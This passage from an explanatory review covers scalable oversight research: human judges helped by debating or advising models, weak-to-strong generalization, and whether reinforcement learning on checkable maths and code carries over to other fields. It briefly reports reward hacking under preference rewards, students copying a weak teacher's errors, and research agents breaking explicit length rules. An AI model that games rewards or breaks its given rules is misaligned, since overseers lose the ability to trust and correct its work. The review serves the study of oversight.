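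Models can also help a judge by cooperating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two advisers look for the exact point on which they disagreed and change their minds. Weak judges then picked the right answer to expert-level questions 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. But the judges mostly accept whatever the advisers agree on, so this works only if the advisers are trying to find the truth, which Jiang and colleagues assume but an overseer can't take for granted.

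### People judging models

In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the result. On factual questions, people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This strategy combines the person's knowledge with the model's but doesn't involve judging the model's reasoning, and it will stop helping once the model knows everything the person does.

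Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a model, and answered again. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on three of the four questions.

| Who answered | Correct |
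|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% could be chance. Reading both arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading the model's answer and then researching it online for about twenty minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by the model, of things to look up. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers who had seen the model's answers.

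People grew more confident in the model's answer as they researched it, even when it was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already believes. A person who checks five statements in a wrong answer and finds four true may become more convinced that the answer is right. The study used models from 2023, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were useful, so better assistance might have been more effective.

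Carro and colleagues gave people stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters argued about claims on ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Across five experiments, 507 participants each judged one case. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

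After reading a debate, participants picked the true claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before, an improvement that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy was highest with weighted voting among several judges, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

So debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, which Irving and colleagues had doubted. But with about a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. GPT-5.2, also one of the judges, picked the true claim 84.8% of the time before reading any debate. People would probably have done better to ask a good model and believe it, provided it was honest. Carro and colleagues also report that what people learned carried over to related claims, but their test doesn't support this (*p* = 1.0).

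The single adviser in this experiment was assigned the wrong side half the time, which makes it easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped people do better than they would with a leading model that simply argued for its own answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't make that comparison either.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

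Developers might rely on the stronger system to learn a task well despite the judge's mistakes, instead of improving the judge. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model to represent the human judge and a large one to represent a future system. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels.

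They measured the result by the share of the gap that the student closed, for which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the definition

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would close none of it.

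When a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) taught GPT-4 (2023) on language tasks, the student typically closed about half the performance gap between the two models. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the student usually performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The student closed nearly 80% of the gap when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions.

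A student can exceed its teacher because, as with human feedback, the labels only have to bring out an ability the student already has. Suppose a weak teacher labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and often gets sarcastic ones wrong. GPT-4, as the student, has already learned from its training text what a favourable review is, and that idea fits most of the labels. But the teacher's mistakes about sarcasm follow a pattern, so a capable student may learn them too, just as a reward model learns the mistakes that most raters share. Rewarding confidence helps the student keep its own answer where it disagrees with the teacher, though it would also help the student keep wrong answers it is confident in.

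The method did especially badly at training reward models, the task closest to what human judges do in practice. Burns and colleagues presented it as a demonstration and did not recommend using it. A model may also find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small network's mistakes, because its training text is full of human ones. The researchers measured the student's success against correct labels. Without those labels, they couldn't have told whether the student had surpassed its teacher or learned some other rule.

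### Testing helped judges as the gap widens

A decisive experiment would compare the same kinds of people judging alone, with a critic, after a debate, and after hearing a leading model argue for the answer it chose. The results would show that help lets people judge the model only if people with help did better than they would by accepting the model's answer. The researchers should report separately on the cases where the model is wrong, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time but catch none of its mistakes.

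The debaters should be trained to win, because developers would use debate in training and a model that is only told to argue for a falsehood may do it badly. The questions should be ones that nobody can answer yet but that events or later proofs will settle, and they should get harder as the models improve. If helped judges kept their advantage across several generations of models while their unaided accuracy fell towards chance, the parity claim would matter little in practice. If the advantage shrank with each generation, help would only have delayed the limit.

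Some questions, such as whether a policy was fair, will never have an independent answer to check judges against. Researchers can plant flaws in arguments about these questions and count how many the judges find with and without help, but this tests only the kinds of flaw they already know how to plant.

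## Whether skill trained on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Developers may not have to judge work on such questions. They could train a model on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and hope that it also gets better at law, medicine and strategy. A student who learns to reason carefully in geometry may also reason more carefully about history, even if nobody marks his history essays.

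People who expect skill to carry over from checkable tasks regard reasoning as largely one skill. Splitting a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and trying another approach are as useful in a diagnosis as in a proof. Others expect AI to improve mainly on tasks where answers can be checked. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. Rewards for correct sums contain no information about which symptoms suggest a rare disease or what makes an essay worth reading. If reasoning transfers well, poor judges limit training much less than the parity claim suggests. If it doesn't, an AI system could prove theorems that nobody else can and still give ordinary advice about policy.

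### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker determines the reward by comparing the model's answer with a stored one or running the model's program against tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a base model this way without first showing it worked solutions. It called the result R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct final answers, and also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. Training then compared each reward *r* with the other rewards for the same question:

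advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. If all 16 are wrong, all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

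R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps with 32 questions each. It produced more than five million answers, and no person had to grade any of them. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, though the reward covered only the final answer and the format.

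R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes these problems to the narrow training, which suggests that the gains did not carry over far. To make R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and other kinds of text, then a final stage that used reward models as well as checkers. It trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another DeepSeek model. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It had been able to train R1-Zero against the checkers for 10,400 steps.

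*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites R1's excellent creative writing as a sign of transfer, since most of R1's reinforcement learning was on reasoning. But R1 had also trained on examples of writing and on preference scores, and R1-Zero, which had neither, wrote poorly. To measure transfer, researchers have to exclude such training.

### Transfer in controlled experiments

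For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of one base model with 14 billion weights only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement for correct final answers, and another by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. The table gives their accuracy on several tests.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
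|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement training on mathematics clearly helped with science and programming, but much less with healthcare questions and hardly at all with following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did, so the model forgot less of what it already knew. This partly explains reinforcement's advantage over imitation.

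Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 publicly available models with the versions their developers had trained them from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results outside those fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and the developers had used many different methods, so Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in programming, and one in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as law and medicine.

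The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 across the other fields. It improved at programming but got worse on questions about law, medicine and finance. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics and got worse at knowledge questions, so training with a field's own checkers doesn't guarantee progress in that field. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a different model, its accuracy in other fields rose by 1.4 points.

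The two teams started with different kinds of model. Huan's model had never been trained to reason at length, and it gained over 40 points on AIME. The small model in Hu's main experiment had already learned to reason by imitating R1. It may have picked up the habits that transfer before the experiment began, so that most of what it had left to learn was specific to mathematics. This would explain the disagreement, but so might size, since Huan's model was about nine times as large.

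Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 questions from each of six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained only on some other field. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting a program's output only when trained directly on those tasks. Every field had automatic rewards, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the base models' training text, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and science but few logic puzzles.

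Mathematics may also be an unusually good subject to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained in one field and tested in another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field the paper covers, while training on the other fields barely raised it for mathematics or even lowered it.

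Some apparent transfer may be superficial. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved a small model's algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. Its rewards jumped early in training because it learned to put answers in the required format, a habit that helps in any subject with an automatic checker.

### Sharpening and extending

Training could raise a model's score without giving it any new abilities, by making it do reliably what it could already do now and then. To find out, researchers let the model try each question *k* times and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt, it solves it at least once with probability

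1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A base model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80%, the model will do far better on a single attempt but hardly better over 64. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier studies found this kind of training mainly brings out what a base model already knows. In some of those studies, models improved even when they were trained on a single example, or when the rewards followed random or wrong labels, which can't have taught them any mathematics.

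Cheng's results were mixed. On a type of logic puzzle that rarely appears in ordinary text, the trained models solved more puzzles than their base models could, even with many attempts. On other tasks, the result depended on the model's size and on how the researchers sampled its answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that training improved results on 90 AIME problems for every number of attempts up to 32. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out sharpening. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has only a 28% chance of solving it within 32, so a trained model could do much better without being able to solve anything new.

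In practice, the distinction matters less as successes become rarer. An answer that a base model would produce once in a billion attempts is useless, so training that made it common would be valuable whatever we called it. Sharpening on checkable tasks can also help on other tasks if it strengthens a general habit, such as the model rechecking its own steps.

### Rewards without a checker

Developers can try to extend rewards to more fields instead of relying on transfer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, did this for medicine, psychology, economics and other subjects with free-text answers. An expert writes a reference answer, and a model judges whether a new answer matches it. Different language models mostly gave the same verdicts when they had a reference answer, and a fairly small model could learn to supply the rewards. Like the clerk's answer sheet, this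 method works only for questions that an expert has already answered, and the models that agreed might share errors.

When a question has many good answers, the reward can be the share of a rubric's items that an answer satisfies, perhaps with more weight on important items. Training may then favour answers that touch on every item but are otherwise poor, so the judges who test the trained model should not use the rubric.

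Yin and colleagues compared several of these approaches under the same conditions. They trained copies of a base model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. In one version, a reward model trained on preferences scored replies to ordinary chat requests without a reference answer. To measure open-ended conversation, they had a language model compare each copy's replies with those of an early version of GPT-4. A second language model repeated the comparison for three of the copies.

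| Training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Conversation, first judge | Conversation, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% | Not tested |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 32.8% |
| Many subjects, reference answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 40.5% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers improved conversation, producing 71% of the reward model's gain on this test and 45% on another test of conversation. But the gains then levelled off. Reference answers in many subjects added little, and an older model trained on 46 times as many such prompts reached only 65.0%. A checker that scores only the final answer doesn't reward the other qualities that make a reply good.

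The last row is more surprising because skill also transferred in the other direction, from chat to mathematics. Training on the reward model's scores for chat requests improved mathematics almost as much as training with the checker did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. This result is easy to trust because mathematics has an answer key. An analysis of the errors also showed that the improvement came mostly from fewer reasoning mistakes, not just better formatting.

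The results for conversation are less certain. Only models judged the replies, and the reward model may favor the same kinds of reply as they do. With the second judge, the lead of training with the reward model over training on checked mathematics shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7, though the order stayed the same. Correcting for length and formatting reduced the lead only slightly. A model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, but these are small models, and each run took only a few hours.

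### Uneven success at AI research

Companies also publish figures on how well AI does real work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks for its own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The table combines figures for different kinds of work taken directly from the report with others from it that appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

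| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

The report doesn't establish that agents did better on some tasks because those tasks are easier to check, and the order of the results doesn't fit that explanation well. Agents did worst at code that serves models, which engineers can test by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's. Communication ranked near the top, although a clear status update is harder to check automatically. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much an agent has to know about the company's own systems. OpenAI warns that researchers may have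 changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

OpenAI's success rates may also leave out the hardest cases. For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company used an AI system to classify outcomes and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and 48 of those succeed. The published rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be from 48% to 88%. If the November report used a similar method, its figures are least informative about the work that is hardest to check.

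OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. According to iXBT, they said people came up with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Another doubted that people would remain better at recognising good ideas for long.

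The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar division in eight projects, most of them in biology. In one, agents rewrote a program that finds where short pieces of genetic code, called reads, belong in a genome. The old program's output served as an answer key, and the new program matched it on 99.8% of single reads. Across the projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, so people had to spend more of their time checking it.

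### Measuring what is hard to check

To find out whether skill carries over to uncheckable tasks, researchers need some way to check those tasks. Most tests avoid this problem. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in a workplace may disagree about whether someone did a task well.

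Huan, Hu and Cheng all scored their models against known answers. They measured transfer to tasks that had no checker during training, which is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check at all. Researchers could extend the design by choosing fields in which experts can establish the answers, with work ranging from a minute to several weeks. One copy of a model would train only on mathematics and programming, with the field's answers hidden from everyone training it. Another would train on the field itself, with access to its answers. If the second copy gains 20 points in medicine and the first gains 12, 60% of the gain carries over. If this share stays about the same as checking takes more work, it is reasonable to expect similar transfer just beyond the point where checking becomes impossible. If it falls steadily, training improves ability mainly where answers are easy to check.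 The questions should be new, because a base model may have read the answers to old ones.

Outcomes can settle some questions that nobody can answer in advance. To compare a model's judgement about research with people's, a laboratory could ask both to pick the most promising of several hundred proposed experiments. It should then run a random sample of all the proposals, because running only the favourites would not show how the rejected ones would have turned out. Such tests have to be large, because with 100 outcomes a success rate of 60% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

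When no outcome can show whether work is good, researchers can ask experts who have long studied the question to judge it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one such trial, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave leading agents the main research questions from two AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

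The reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. AI reviews that the agents requested had raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. In these two cases, then, AI could recognise many of the faults but couldn't repair them. The agents also broke explicit rules on paper length, which a program could easily have checked, so a lack of checkers doesn't explain all of their failures.

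Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. A larger trial could give human teams the same question, time and budget. An editor could rewrite all the papers in one style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had written them. Two groups of experts who had studied the question separately could then review every paper, which would show how much the verdict depends on the reviewers.
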